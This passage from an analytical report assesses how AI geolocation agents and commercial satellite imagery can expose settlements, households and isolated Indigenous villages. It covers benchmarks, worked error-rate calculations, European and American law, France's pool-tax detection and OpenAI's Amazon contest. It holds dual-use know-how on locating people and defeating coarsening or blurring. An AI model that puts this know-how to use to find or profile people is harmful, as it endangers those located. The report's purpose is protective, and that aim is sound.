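Cost is no longer much of an obstacle. In *Not Where You Think* (October 2026), Shi, Xiao and colleagues assembled 525 ordinary outdoor photographs from around the world, leaving out famous landmarks and anything that stated the location directly. Gemini 3 Flash placed 25.7 per cent of them within 1 kilometre of the true location, at about 17 cents a photograph, and GPT-5 mini placed 17.0 per cent, at about 12 cents. Either model therefore cost just under 70 cents per correctly placed photograph, although a user would still have to find out which placements were correct.

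The software around the model made a large difference. GPT-5 mini placed 7.6 per cent of the photographs within 1 kilometre of their true location when the researchers simply asked it for the location, 11.1 per cent when it could also search the web, and 17.0 per cent when it also followed their structured procedure. Testing a model alone can therefore badly underestimate an agent built on it.

Shi and colleagues mainly aimed to protect people who post photographs. Their software changes a few small details in a photograph before its owner posts it, which cut the share of photographs located to within 1 kilometre to 3.8 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash and 2.5 per cent for GPT-5 mini. The relief agency could use it on its own pictures, as long as nobody needs them as evidence, but it cannot control what residents and visitors post.

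Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?* argues that these abilities threaten people whether experts or the public use them, and lists covert surveillance and discriminatory policing among the immediate risks. It also accepts that investigative journalists may benefit. A study from the same research effort, *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (2025), tested 25 models on four sets of images. The models did poorly on generic street views but reached 61 per cent accuracy on some other photographs. An average across all kinds of pictures would hide that difference, which matters to someone deciding whether to post a photograph.

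### More answers, and more wrong ones

Among these photograph tests, Zhang, Wu and colleagues' *GEO-Detective* (2025) comes closest to comparing results with and without an agent. It tested OpenAI's o3 on 1,000 photographs, both alone and inside an agent with tools such as image search. On the 349 photographs it classed as difficult, the agent raised the share placed in the right country from 35.5 to 40.1 per cent. On moderately difficult ones, the agent did slightly worse than o3 alone.

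With the tools, o3 also answered much more often. On the difficult photographs, it replied "unknown" 45.8 per cent of the time alone and 22.6 per cent as an agent. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a gain in confidence, but wrong answers also increased if "unknown" means that the model named no country. On that assumption, o3 named the wrong country for an estimated 18.7 per cent of the photographs alone (100 − 35.5 − 45.8) and 37.3 per cent as an agent.

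With the tools, about 16 more photographs got right answers and 65 more got wrong ones. Accuracy alone would show only a modest improvement, not the increase in wrong answers. That increase may be acceptable to a journalist who checks every answer, but an armed group might act on the answers unchecked and harm people in the wrongly named places.

### A test with and without the agent

To find out what its agent adds, the agency should test it with people. It could recruit beginners and trained analysts, and randomly assign the members of each group to work with or without the agent. Everyone should have the same ordinary tools, including a search engine, a map viewer and the free image catalogues. If the people working without the agent had only the image, the agent would look far more useful than it is.

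Some participants should use the best agent that anyone can download instead of the agency's own. Suppose beginners find 20 per cent of the test sites with ordinary tools, 60 per cent with the downloaded agent and 65 per cent with the agency's. The agency's agent then adds 45 points over ordinary tools but only 5 over the downloaded agent, so closing the agency's service would reduce what beginners can find by only 5 points.

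The sites have to be invented or belong to people who have agreed to take part. The agency could paste shelters into pictures of empty land, or put up tents on a farm with the owner's permission and order an image. Pasted shelters are cheaper, but a detector may find them easier or harder to spot than real ones, so a few real tents are worth the expense. Most of the sites should be empty, because a test can't measure false positives if every site has shelters.

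For each site, the agency should record the time, the cost, and whether the participant made a correct find, made a false find or missed something. The time has to include waiting for the agent and checking its answers, because the agent's speed alone can be misleading.

Suppose an analyst spends 30 minutes on each of 200 sites, so the search takes 100 hours. An agent that spends 2 minutes on each site finishes in under 7 hours, which is 15 times as fast, not counting any time spent checking for errors.

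Say that 40 of the 200 sites hold shelters. The analyst finds 36 of them and reports no false ones, since the 30 minutes include a second look. The agent finds 32 but also flags 15 per cent of the 160 empty sites, which is 24 false finds. A person then needs 10 minutes to check each of the 56 flagged sites. The time per correct find is

*T* = (*N* × *t* + *F* × *v*) / *C*

where *N* is the number of sites, *t* the time spent searching each one, *F* the number of flagged sites that need checking, *v* the time each check takes and *C* the number of correct finds. For the agent this is (200 × 2 + 56 × 10) / 32, or 30 minutes. For the analyst it is 200 × 30 / 36, or about 167 minutes. With checking included, the agent is between five and six times as fast instead of 15.

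The picture changes when shelters are rarer. Suppose the same 40 sites are hidden among 2,000, and the error rates stay the same.

| | Analyst, 200 sites | Agent, 200 sites | Analyst, 2,000 sites | Agent, 2,000 sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours searching | 100 | 7 | 1,000 | 67 |
| Hours checking | Included | 9 | Included | 54 |
| Correct finds | 36 | 32 | 36 | 32 |
| False finds before checking | 0 | 24 | 0 | 294 |
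| Hours per correct find | 2.8 | 0.5 | 27.8 | 3.8 |

A thousand hours is about six months of full-time work, which few small groups would take on. The agent and a checker need 121 hours, or about three weeks. This is the clearest case of an agent making a task possible, even though it finds fewer of the sites than the analyst.

Without checking, about 90 per cent of the list from the larger search would be wrong. The relief agency would never send water trucks based on that list, but someone planning air strikes or raids might be less careful. The agency should therefore report results both with and without checking.

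The test also has to be large enough. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference between two success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs roughly

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

independent attempts. To detect a rise from 60 to 80 per cent, that is about 80. To detect one as small as the rise from 35.5 to 40.1 per cent in *GEO-Detective*, it is more than 1,700. Twenty attempts by one person count for less than single attempts by twenty people, because a skilled person tends to do well on all of them. A trial with a dozen volunteers could reveal a dramatic effect, but if it found no significant difference, the agency would have learned very little.

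Any result will also go out of date. On Earth-Bench, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 in the same agent added 13 points, so the agency should repeat at least a small version of the test whenever it changes the model behind its service.

### What existing benchmarks leave unmeasured

The benchmarks test agents on ordinary analytical tasks, but the scores are also some evidence about harmful uses, since the same request can serve a harmless or a harmful purpose. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that satellite data combined with places, dates or outside sources may expose conflict areas, disaster zones and Indigenous lands. However, none of their six task families is designed to measure how often an agent would expose them.

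The scores also give an agent no credit for declining. EO-Gym counts a run without any tool calls as a failure, which is sensible for harmless questions but would penalise an agent for refusing a dangerous one. In *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?*, Yang et al. (2026) tested whether 14 models disclose only as much about a photograph's location as is appropriate given what it shows. The models often revealed too much in sensitive contexts. The agency would need a similar test for overhead images, which usually show no face or bedroom to signal that the subject is private.

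EO-Gym also doesn't test linking, because its agents don't join images to news reports or phone tracks. It measures effort by the number of tool calls, which can't be converted into the hours and money a real user would save.

Coverage is also uneven across regions. Only 39 of Shi and colleagues' 525 photographs come from Africa, compared with 199 from North America. In Qian and colleagues' tests, models scored 42.7 per cent higher on a mainly European and American set of street-level images than on a mainly Chinese set. An agent may therefore be worse at finding people in a place like Ardova than its average score suggests. This gives people there only weak protection, because someone with local images could fine-tune a model to close the gap.

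A public benchmark of questions about finding displaced people, with worked answers, could be used to train a model to find them. In EO-Gym, training on fewer than 8,000 examples was enough for a small model to outperform every hosted model. The agency could reduce this risk by using invented sites and publishing only the benchmark's design and the scores.

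## Judging the risk to individuals and households

The examples so far involve risks to whole settlements. In a city at peace, residents are more likely to worry about risks to themselves. A viewer who already has someone's address can learn a good deal about their household from satellite images. The usual reassurance that these images can't identify anyone is true only in the sense that a viewer can't recognise a stranger in them.

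Suppose hail damages roofs across Hallin, an invented European city of 90,000 homes. The council buys a satellite image at 25-centimetre resolution to plan repairs. It now wants to put the image online with an address search and an AI agent that answers questions about it. It first has to work out what a stranger could learn about the people at any one address.

### Recognising a person

Seen from directly above, an adult is roughly 50 centimetres across the shoulders and 30 centimetres from front to back, and covers about two pixels in the council's image. A 2014 international standard for security cameras recommends 250 pixels per metre, or 4 millimetres per pixel, for identifying a stranger. The council's image is more than sixty times too coarse for that, and it mostly shows the tops of people's heads.

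The council's image is about as detailed as any optical satellite image on sale, including those in Apollo Mapping's *Featured Product*. Colour is often coarser than the advertised resolution suggests. The Polar Geospatial Center's *Vantor Satellite Constellation* lists the WorldView Legion satellites at 34 centimetres in black and white but only 1.36 metres in colour. Suppliers combine the two, so the resulting image shows a parked car's shape more reliably than its colour.

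Airbus (2026) plans to launch a satellite with a finer resolution of about 20 centimetres in early 2028, and Vantor (2026) expects to have its own as soon as 2029. At that resolution, a person would cover about four pixels.

The OECD's article on access to satellite data mentions a commercial 10-centimetre sensor that reached orbit in March 2025. This appears to be Albedo's Clarity-1, which never produced images that sharp. According to Albedo's *Clarity-1* (2026), the devices that steer the satellite failed, and the company lost contact with it after nine months. By then Albedo had decided to stop selling images (Payload's *Albedo Drops its Commercial Imagery Business*). The US regulator had licensed the company to sell 10-centimetre images, so the law was not the obstacle (Payload's *Albedo Granted NOAA License to Sell 10cm Satellite Imagery*). Another company may manage to produce 10-centimetre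 images, but a person would cover only about 15 pixels in them.

### Profiling a household

The council's image is sharp enough to tell a van from a hatchback, but far too coarse to show a number plate. A viewer can also see a new extension, a swimming pool or a tarpaulin over a damaged roof. If the viewer knows who lives at the address, each of these details is a fact about a named person. If that person lives alone, a two-pixel figure in the garden is probably them.

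Older images may also let a buyer work out roughly when an owner built an extension and whether that was before the permit. Vantor's archive goes back to 1999, according to NASA's *Vantor Archive Imagery Added to Satellite Data Explorer* (2026).

Absence is harder to read. Say that a household is away in 5 per cent of weeks and always takes the car. When the family is at home, the car is still missing from half of midday images, because someone has driven to work. If a burglar has three midday images from one week and the car is in none of them, the probability that the family is away is

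0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5³) = 0.30

When a family is at home, its car might be missing at dawn only one time in ten. Three dawn images without the car would raise the probability that the family is away to 98 per cent, if the images are independent. If the car were at a repair shop all week, the second and third images would add nothing, and the probability would stay at 34 per cent, as it was after the first. So the time of day and the number of images can matter more than their sharpness.

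Ordinary customers can buy such images. McAmis, Sim and colleagues ordered two new 75-centimetre images of their university campus for *Over Fences and Into Yards* (2024). Each cost about $175 and arrived within a couple of days, and nobody at the seller asked any questions. Two older companies were less convenient, with minimum orders or offers of $5,000 and $15,000.

Even $175 is poor value for spying on one household. A neighbour can look over the fence for free, and a drone costs little to fly again once someone has bought it. In the OECD article, Marit Undseth and Claire Jolly conclude that individual privacy is probably not the main issue, largely because other ways of tracking people are generally cheaper. They accept that sharp images could reveal a person's schedule or the contents of a fenced garden. But they are more concerned about what satellites reveal about groups, such as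 people in refugee camps, and about buyers who know more than sellers about the water on a piece of land.

No neighbour or drone pilot can match satellite imagery when the target is everyone in an area. Each of the campus images covered more than 9 square miles, or about 23 square kilometres. At 1,000 homes per square kilometre, an image that size would show 23,000 homes for $175, or less than a cent each. An agent increases the risk to residents because the buyer no longer has to look through the images. For example, a dishonest roofing firm could ask Hallin's agent for every address with a tarpaulin on the roof.

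### How people weigh privacy against usefulness

McAmis and colleagues bought the images while preparing a survey of 99 people in the United States. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and avoided mentioning privacy at the start. Only 32 per cent already knew that companies sell satellite images to the public. When asked about possible harms, 52 per cent explicitly mentioned privacy.

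The survey then paired a useful application with an intrusive one that needed similar detail, and participants had to allow both or neither. Only 21 per cent would let satellites count cars at hospitals to track disease if an employer could also check whether a sick employee's car was at home. Twenty-six per cent would let images help an insurer confirm fire losses if someone could also count visitors in a former partner's garden, and 58 per cent would allow their use to find a lost hiker even if the same images showed what a celebrity was doing at home.

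Purpose and place both affected respondents' answers. Seventy-eight per cent found it acceptable to image unpermitted building work, but only 11 per cent found it acceptable to image backyards, where much of that work happens. Seventy-one per cent said police should have access, compared with 19 per cent for employers and 16 per cent for romantic partners.

Most participants accepted images of themselves at resolutions between 1 and 15 centimetres, finer than the optical images now on sale. But 84 per cent objected to having such images taken more than once a day, and 36 per cent objected to more than once a year. Vantor's satellites can already photograph a place up to 15 times a day, and the company plans to photograph places as often as every 15 minutes.

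Most respondents (68 per cent) chose the statement that images should cost money and that access should depend on the purpose. Only 12 per cent wanted images to be free for everyone. McAmis and colleagues see a conflict with the movement for open satellite data, but the statement did not distinguish sharp images from 10-metre ones, in which a house covers a pixel or two. People who object to free, sharp images of their gardens might accept free 10-metre images, such as those from Sentinel-2.

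The sample was only 99 people, of whom 65 per cent were men, 83 per cent were white and 63 per cent were Democrats. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 8 points on a result of 21 per cent. Republicans were much more willing to allow both halves of a pair, but there were only 17 of them. The forced pairs also make it hard to separate people's reasons, since the hiker question offered both a bigger benefit and a less sympathetic victim. Hallin's council could use the same questions, but it would need to ask its own residents.

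### Undeclared swimming pools in France

The French tax authority, DGFiP, has done what Hallin's residents might fear and published some of the results. In France, a permanent private pool raises the property tax on a home, and many owners don't declare theirs. In late 2021, DGFiP began a trial in nine *départements* that contain about a fifth of the taxed pools in mainland France.

Software traced the outlines of pools in aerial photographs, and a second program compared them with owners' declarations. A tax official checked every mismatch before anyone wrote to the owner. McAmis and colleagues say the images came from Google Earth, but DGFiP's *L’intelligence artificielle au service de la lutte contre la fraude* (2022) says they were public photographs from the national mapping institute. Google supplied computing power. The institute takes the photographs from aircraft at 25-centimetre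 resolution, the same as Hallin's satellite image.

The trial found 20,356 undeclared pools, which brought in nearly €10 million, including back taxes. DGFiP then extended the search to the rest of mainland France, and by June 2023 it had contacted more than 120,000 owners. It has since begun looking for undeclared buildings too.

DGFiP reports that over 94 per cent of the owners in the trial confirmed that their pool was taxable. Yet a 2025 report for the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, says that more than 60 per cent of the software's detections are false. Both figures can be right because the first describes cases that officials had already checked. The software misclassified farm tarpaulins and solar panels as pools, and assigned some real pools to neighbours whose houses were closer. DGFiP told the deputies that it had deliberately accepted this error rate because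 a stricter setting would have missed more untaxed property.

A rough calculation suggests that officials examined more than 30,000 properties where there was nothing to tax. The residents would never have heard about it. If 20,356 pools are 94 per cent of the cases in which officials wrote to an owner, they wrote in about 21,700 cases. If those cases were the 40 per cent of detections that were genuine, the software made about 54,000 detections, of which more than 30,000 were false. If officials had not checked the detections before writing, most of the letters would have gone to the wrong people.

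Early on, one deputy called the trial unconvincing in a written question to the Assemblée nationale, and a tax officials' union put the error rate in the test phase at three or four pools in ten, according to ActuIA's *AI and tax fraud*. The union may have counted errors at a different stage from DGFiP.

Neither DGFiP's results nor the parliamentary report gives the number of appeals, which is a serious gap. A pool's tax status depends on whether the owner could move it without demolishing it, which an image often can't show. The deputies found that officials frequently had to discuss it with the owner. Some owners may have paid a small bill to avoid an argument, and the 94 per cent would include them.

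### When an image becomes personal data in Europe

DGFiP processed the photographs on rented servers, but extracted only outlines and coordinates from them. It matched these to taxpayers inside its own secure system, which its contractors could not access. European data protection law gives an organisation good reason to separate the two steps, because matching most clearly turns a picture of a pool into information about a person.

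The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The EU's highest court explained in *Nowak*, a 2017 case about an exam script, that information relates to a person if it is linked to them by its content, purpose or effect. European regulators had used the value of a house as an example in 2007. The value is a fact about a building when someone uses it to illustrate local prices, but it becomes personal data when an official uses it to work out the owner's tax.

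A person is identifiable if someone could name them by means reasonably likely to be used, taking cost, time and technology into account. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Breyer* (2016) that some of the information needed to identify the person can be held by someone else. In September 2025, in a case about coded survey comments, it added that the same data can be personal for one holder and not for another.

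For Hallin, a count of damaged roofs in each district is not personal data. A list of addresses with damaged roofs almost certainly is, because the council has a register of who lives where. The image with an address search probably is too, since the search is meant to link the image to a particular home. The agent's answer about number 14 would be personal data even if it were wrong, and the resident could demand a correction.

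None of this forbids publication. The council would need a legal basis, which could be a public task instead of consent. It would have to tell residents what it was doing, unless contacting them took disproportionate effort. In most cases it would also have to consider their objections.

### What American courts have said

The Fourth Amendment is the main American limit on government surveillance, but it does not restrict private parties such as neighbours or insurers. In *Dow Chemical v. United States* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that the Environmental Protection Agency had not conducted a search when it hired a photographer to fly over a chemical plant. Enlargements of the photographs could show power lines half an inch thick, far finer detail than in any satellite image on sale today.

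The majority qualified the ruling by stressing that the plant was not next to a home. It also suggested that police might need a warrant to use advanced equipment that the public could not generally get, such as satellites. That seemed to protect homeowners in 1986, but the same reasoning might count against them now that a member of the public can order a satellite image for $175.

*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) concerned tracking over time rather than detailed observation. Investigators had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's phone location records, with about 100 points a day. The records were coarse, and some could place the phone only within several square miles. The Supreme Court still held, again by five to four, that obtaining even seven days of such records was a search, because they let police reconstruct a person's movements long afterwards.

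A federal appeals court applied this reasoning to aerial photography in *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021). Planes had photographed about 90 per cent of Baltimore once a second during the day, and the police contractor kept the images, in which each person was only a dot, for 45 days. The flights stopped at night, which interrupted each person's track, but the majority noted that people tend to start and end their days at home, so analysts could often identify the person. The court held, by eight votes to seven, that the programme was probably unconstitutional.

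It is unclear how far this helps someone photographed by satellite. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour moves about 14 metres between Baltimore's images, but it could travel 12.5 kilometres between satellite images taken 15 minutes apart, so nobody could follow it through traffic. However, a year of such satellite images might show whose car was parked overnight outside which house, and that information can be as private as any journey.

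No court has settled whether police need a warrant to buy one sharp satellite image of a garden, or how many images over how long would amount to the tracking in *Carpenter*. Courts also haven't settled whether it counts as a search when an agent looks through an archive that a company built for other customers. States can be stricter. Alaska's supreme court ruled in 2024 that the state's constitution requires a warrant before police use a zoom lens from a plane to look into the land around a home. The EU's highest court has yet to decide whether a satellite image of houses is personal data before anyone links it to an address.

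### Whether present law is enough

People who think existing law is sufficient can point out that stalking and burglary are crimes regardless of how the offender chose the victim. The GDPR can cover a list of damaged roofs without mentioning satellites. Some people see nothing private about a view from above. One of the survey participants wrote, "Public is public. Get a garage if you don't like it."

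McAmis and colleagues want new rules, and the strongest reason for them is that people cannot use their rights over an image they don't know about. Most of their participants did not know the market existed, and the seller of the campus images did not tell anyone on the campus. A jealous former partner in Europe might also argue that looking at one house is a purely personal activity, which the GDPR exempts. Few countries have specific rules on satellite data, and the OECD describes the rules of those that do, including France and the United States, as serving national security.

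The French case suggests that the law works when the person or body using the imagery has to act openly. To collect the money, the state has to send the taxpayer a letter, and the taxpayer can reply and challenge the bill. Someone who only looks at the images never has to reveal it, so in practice the law offers almost no protection against them. McAmis and colleagues suggest a public record of all image requests from outside government. That might deter a stalker, but it would also let an armed group see which valleys a relief agency was watching.

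### Consent, opt-outs and blurring

Asking for consent would not solve Hallin's problem. A satellite photographs everyone under its path at once, including tenants, children and visitors whom the council has no way to ask. If the council asked only one person per home and 98 per cent agreed, the chance that all 50 homes on a street agreed would be 0.98⁵⁰, or 36 per cent. Nearly two-thirds of such streets would have at least one home that had not agreed. People who later withdrew consent also could not recall the copies that others had downloaded.

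Opt-outs are more practical because silence counts as agreement. Before Google launched Street View in 20 German cities in 2010, about 244,000 households, just under 3 per cent of the total, asked it to blur their homes. The blurring hid these homes from casual viewers on Google's site, but it also made the homes conspicuous, and vandals in Essen threw eggs at some of them.

Blurring a house on the council's website would not hide it in a company's archive. Even on the website, the agent could still report a tarpaulin at number 14 if the council let it read the original file. McAmis and colleagues propose services that answer questions without releasing the raw image, but for a household the answer can be as revealing as the picture. The council would have to remove the home from the file before the agent analysed it, and from any existing list of damaged roofs.

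## Judging the risk to remote and Indigenous communities

Hallin's residents can read the council's notice, object to it and demand a correction. People in a forest village who avoid all outsiders can do none of this, and a visitor's cold might kill them whether or not the visitor knows anyone's name. Such a village stands to lose its group privacy, which is a community's interest in not being located, classified or tracked, even when no member is named.

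Suppose a conservation group uses an AI agent to map clearings in Orvane, an invented rainforest, because a new clearing is often the first sign of an illegal mine. The group wants to publish the map and let anyone ask the agent questions. One of the clearings holds the houses and gardens of about 60 people who have driven away every visitor. Other communities in Orvane trade with outsiders but don't want strangers to know where their burial grounds are.

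### Who is at risk, and from what

According to a book that Bond (2025) describes, Brazil has records of 119 peoples living in voluntary isolation, some of them in places without legal protection. Walker, Flinn and colleagues (2023), in *Remote sensing evidence for population growth of isolated indigenous societies in Amazonia*, estimate only 30 to 50 in all of Amazonia. Unconfirmed reports may explain part of the gap.

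Newspapers usually call these peoples "uncontacted", but many know about outsiders and avoid them because of past violence. The American Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples instead uses the term "voluntarily isolated", according to an essay from the Society for Cultural Anthropology. That term implies that isolation is a decision, which outsiders can respect or override.

The first danger is disease, because isolated people have no immunity to many common infections. Disease and violence have wiped out whole peoples soon after first contact, according to Survival International's *A Dangerous Controversy*. Missionaries and tourists can bring infections without meaning harm. Loggers, gold miners and drug traffickers have also attacked people who were in their way.

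Communities in regular contact with outsiders face more risk to their land, because a good map can lead people to timber, ore or a sacred place. In land disputes, satellite images can also do harm when they fail to show signs of people. Brasil de Fato reports that Funai, Brazil's Indigenous agency, cited satellite images in an opinion that cast doubt on fieldworkers' evidence of an isolated people. OPI, an independent organisation of specialists, replied that such people often plant gardens under the trees, where satellites can miss them, or plant none at all.

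### Robert Walker's satellite studies

Robert Walker, an anthropologist at the University of Missouri, has studied isolated villages by satellite for more than a decade. For *Remote sensing and conservation of isolated indigenous villages in Amazonia* (2014), Walker, Hamilton and Groth bought images of five villages at 50-centimetre resolution, traced the clearings and counted the visible houses. Based on Funai's population estimates, about 510 people lived on 58 hectares of cleared land, or about 9 people per hectare, compared with 0.7 in a sample of 71 contacted villages.

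The researchers wanted to build a monitoring programme that would help governments protect isolated peoples. The usual alternative was to fly over the villages, which cost about $1,500 an hour and made people flee or shoot arrows at the plane. Satellite images cost about $10 per square kilometre and didn't frighten people. The paper also suggests that facial recognition might be useful one day if researchers dealt with the ethical concerns, which shows how far a protective programme could expand.

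In *Are Isolated Indigenous Populations Headed toward Extinction?*, Walker, Kesler and Hill (2016) used the clearings of eight groups over 10 to 14 years as a sign of population growth. One group was large and growing, while the other seven had fewer than 120 people each and showed no sizeable growth. Walker and his co-authors recommended that governments contact the groups that were not growing, provided that well-funded medical teams could stay for a long time.

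The 2023 study looked again at the largest group and found that the area it cleared had grown by about 17 per cent a year since 2015. Walker and colleagues took this as tentative support for leaving such groups alone. But at that rate the cleared area doubles in under four and a half years, while a population growing by 4 per cent a year, which is very fast for humans, takes almost 18 years to double. Walker and colleagues acknowledge that better access to steel tools may explain much of the difference. Cleared area is therefore a rough guide to population, and on its own it is a poor basis for a decision as dangerous as making contact.

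Kim Hill and Walker had already proposed contact in *Science* in 2015. Indigenous organisations across South America called the proposal "dangerous and illegal" in Survival International's *Open letter to U.S. anthropologists Kim Hill and Robert S. Walker*. Funai also rejected it and, according to Griffin, recalled that Brazil's practices in the 1970s and 1980s had led to widespread loss of life among isolated peoples. Forest Peoples Programme's *Controlled contact or leave them alone?* treats contact as a question of self-determination.

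The open letter describes the proposal as forced contact, which is not quite accurate, because the 2016 paper recommends that governments protect people's land better instead if they refuse peaceful contact. Even so, measurements that researchers took to protect isolated peoples became evidence for a policy that many Indigenous organisations consider a grave threat to those peoples. The Orvane group should expect other people to draw their own conclusions from its map too.

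Walker and his co-authors have consistently withheld exact locations. In 2014 they explained that adventurers, missionaries, drug traffickers, loggers and settlers were known to contact and harm isolated people. In 2023 they published their code but not the location data.

That reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. In Smithsonian Magazine's *Protecting the World’s Last Isolated Communities From Above*, Walker acknowledged that someone might be able to use the data to find the villages. Glenn Shepard, an anthropologist at Brazil's Goeldi Museum, worried that a television producer might try to make a show there. Walker replied that people need to know about the problem and think about solutions. That is a good reason to publish the findings, but a weaker reason to publish details that could help someone find a village.

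### Counting clearings instead of kilometres

The Orvane group's first idea is to publish the isolated village's location only as a 10-by-10-kilometre square. This is coarsening, which means lowering the precision of an image, coordinate or date before release. It is one of the most common ways to protect a location, but it works worst in places like Orvane.

How well a 100-square-kilometre square conceals a location depends on what else is in it. At 1,000 homes per square kilometre, it would hold all 90,000 homes in Hallin, and a burglar who knew only the square would know almost nothing. The square in Orvane holds a single clearing, and a free 10-metre image would show it clearly. The square would be 1,000 pixels by 1,000, which fits on a large computer screen, and a 2-hectare clearing would be a pale patch of 200 pixels in unbroken green. Anyone with the image could find it in a minute.

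The rule is to count the places within the published area that look alike, rather than rely on the area's size. This is the candidate count from the Ardova example, with the published square as the search area.

Walker and Hamilton (2019), in *Machine learning with remote sensing data to locate uncontacted indigenous villages*, searched the forest within 100 kilometres of five clusters of isolated villages. Five circles of that size cover up to 157,000 square kilometres, nearly four times the area of Switzerland. The software narrowed the search to only 20 clearings.

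If those 20 were spread evenly, a 10-kilometre square would contain 0.013 of them on average. A square would have to be about 280 kilometres on each side to contain ten, or somewhat smaller if the circles overlap, and a location that vague would be useless for most research.

The group should do its counting in the sharpest images a searcher could buy. In 2014, Walker and his co-authors described an area with more than 30 clearings that all turned out to be natural. A village among them would have more than 30 lookalikes in a coarse image, but might have none in an image sharp enough to show its roofs. At the price they gave, sharp images of a 100-square-kilometre area would have cost about $1,000.

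Moving the point by a random distance has the same weakness, and a second one if the group updates its map. If each monthly version shifts the village by a new random amount, typically 10 kilometres, someone who averages 12 versions can reduce the typical error to about 10/√12, or 2.9 kilometres. To prevent this, the group would have to keep the same shift in every version.

Deleting the village doesn't work either if the rest of the map is complete, because anyone could compare the map with a public one of forest loss and look for the missing clearing. The group would do better to leave out a large block of forest whose boundary doesn't depend on the village's location, such as an entire protected area.

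### What Brazil's Indigenous agency keeps back

According to its *Informação Técnica*, Funai restricts the archive of its territorial monitoring office, partly because disclosure could endanger staff and Indigenous communities.

That protection depends on officials marking each file correctly. Funai's staff guide, *Módulo de Pesquisa Pública*, says that anyone can read the full contents of new files marked "public" from 1 June 2026, without logging in. Older files stay closed until someone reviews them. Openness is the legal default, and officials must justify every restriction. That is a sensible rule for a public agency, but one mislabelled field report could now expose a village to anyone who searches, including an AI agent that reads every new file.

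Too much secrecy also has drawbacks. Smithsonian Magazine reports that Brazil and Peru use satellite images to monitor isolated peoples but do not publish the findings, so advocates cannot see them. In the same article, Fiona Watson of Survival International says that Funai, Brazil's Indigenous affairs agency, is under constant attack from farming interests in Congress. If political pressure made the agency stop watching an area, outsiders might not notice.

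Brazilian policy also gives communities a say. An ordinance from Funai (2006) recognises that they alone decide which images need protection from commercial use or unwanted disclosure. But the ordinance governs entry to Indigenous land, which satellite operators don't need to enter. Funai's guidelines on recently contacted peoples call for consultation on filming, publishing the results and land-management projects. In 2025 the government revived a council on isolated and recently contacted peoples, which can propose ways to protect their territories. CTI (2025) reports that Apib, the national association of Indigenous organisations, has a seat on the council.

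### The OpenAI to Z Challenge

The question of consent came up in a contest that OpenAI held in 2025. OpenAI (2025) offered $400,000 in cash prizes to people who used its models to find hidden archaeological sites in the Amazon. Contestants could combine satellite images, laser scans of the ground, colonial diaries and oral maps. OpenAI asked them to verify each location by two independent methods, and based a fifth of the marks on how easily others could repeat the work. In a guide, it recommended old expedition books that contain "Indigenous village positions you can geocode".

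Those rules reward good science, but they also reward people for producing the mosaic effect and publishing instructions for it.

Eleven days after the launch, the Brazilian archaeology society (SAB) objected in its *Ofício n˚ 08/2025* (2025) that the organisers had not mentioned free, prior and informed consultation with local communities. In SAB's view, Convention 169 of the International Labour Organization requires this even for the use of remote-sensing images. The convention binds the countries that ratify it, so it is less clear what it required of OpenAI. SAB also warned that using data about threatened territories without consent could irreversibly harm people's safety and survival.

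Brazil's Indigenous ministry demanded that OpenAI halt the contest until the company clarified its aims, according to *Where should archaeologists dig next?* (Ravindranath, 2025). OpenAI replied that it was following local laws and that all the data were already public. The winning team identified 67 patches of about a square mile each as possible sites. The team had no plans to visit these areas, and one member said that before any visit they would consider carefully how to avoid disturbing people there.

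One of the judges, the archaeologist Sarah Parcak, said the contest's datasets left out areas known to contain uncontacted groups. That was a sensible precaution, but it could not protect groups nobody had confirmed and did little for communities in regular contact with outsiders. OpenAI's reply that the data were public does not address the risk from linking them. The articles and letters about the contest do not report that it led anyone to a village, so the objections to it are the risk and the lack of consent.

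### What communities gain from the same images

Governments can hardly protect land without knowing where people live. Kesler and Walker's *Geographic Distribution of Isolated Indigenous Societies in Amazonia* (2015) notes that nobody had tested whether Brazil's Indigenous territories protect isolated peoples, partly because their exact locations were unknown. At a seminar in Brazil, a speaker quoted by the Heinrich Böll Foundation (2026) said that Indigenous peoples need to use technology because their rights are under threat.

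Satellite imagery can help isolated people, as the search for a missing Yanomami village shows. In late 2014 the villagers abandoned their home in an area that gold miners had invaded, and for a year and a half nobody outside knew whether they were alive. Walker and Hamilton describe how the Missouri researchers found signs of them in public satellite data and ordered a sharp image in May 2016, which showed large new gardens and a slightly bigger communal house. The researchers gave the location first to Funai and Hutukara, the Yanomami association, which both had a duty to protect the village.

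Communities can also take part in collecting the data. *Unpacking OpenAI's Amazonian Archaeology Initiative* (Regattieri, 2025) describes Amazônia Revelada, which combines laser scans of the forest with residents' observations on the ground. Researchers walk the land with residents to record archaeological and cultural sites, under formal partnerships and with recognition from the federal heritage agency. A record of long occupation may help a community defend its land against loggers and miners.

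Regattieri presents the project as the opposite of OpenAI's contest, but doesn't say who holds the scans or who can refuse a request for them. A community can do much of the fieldwork and still have no control over the files. Before the Orvane group sets up a similar project, it should agree in writing where the original images will be stored, who can approve a copy and who will keep the data when the funding ends. The agreement could, for example, let the communities receive every alert about a new clearing first and choose which ones to send to the police or the press.

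### Consent, the CARE principles and data labels

Free, prior and informed consent means that a community can agree or refuse without pressure, before the project starts, and with a proper understanding of what could follow. The Orvane group should show each community what it plans to publish and what a stranger could learn by combining the map with other data. One leader's signature may not be enough if the community normally makes such decisions together.

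Community members should be able to ask the agent about their own land and see how much it gets right, because a description of it is not enough. The group should also ask for consent again when it connects the agent to a stronger model or a new source of data, because people agreed only to what the earlier version could do.

The CARE principles for Indigenous data governance apply after a community agrees as well as before. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Regattieri explains that the Global Indigenous Data Alliance developed the principles in 2019 to complement the FAIR principles, which encourage scientists to make data easy to find and reuse. In Orvane, the CARE principles might mean the following.

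| Principle | For the map | For the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Collective benefit | Communities get warnings of new mines before the public does | Communities can use it in their own languages |
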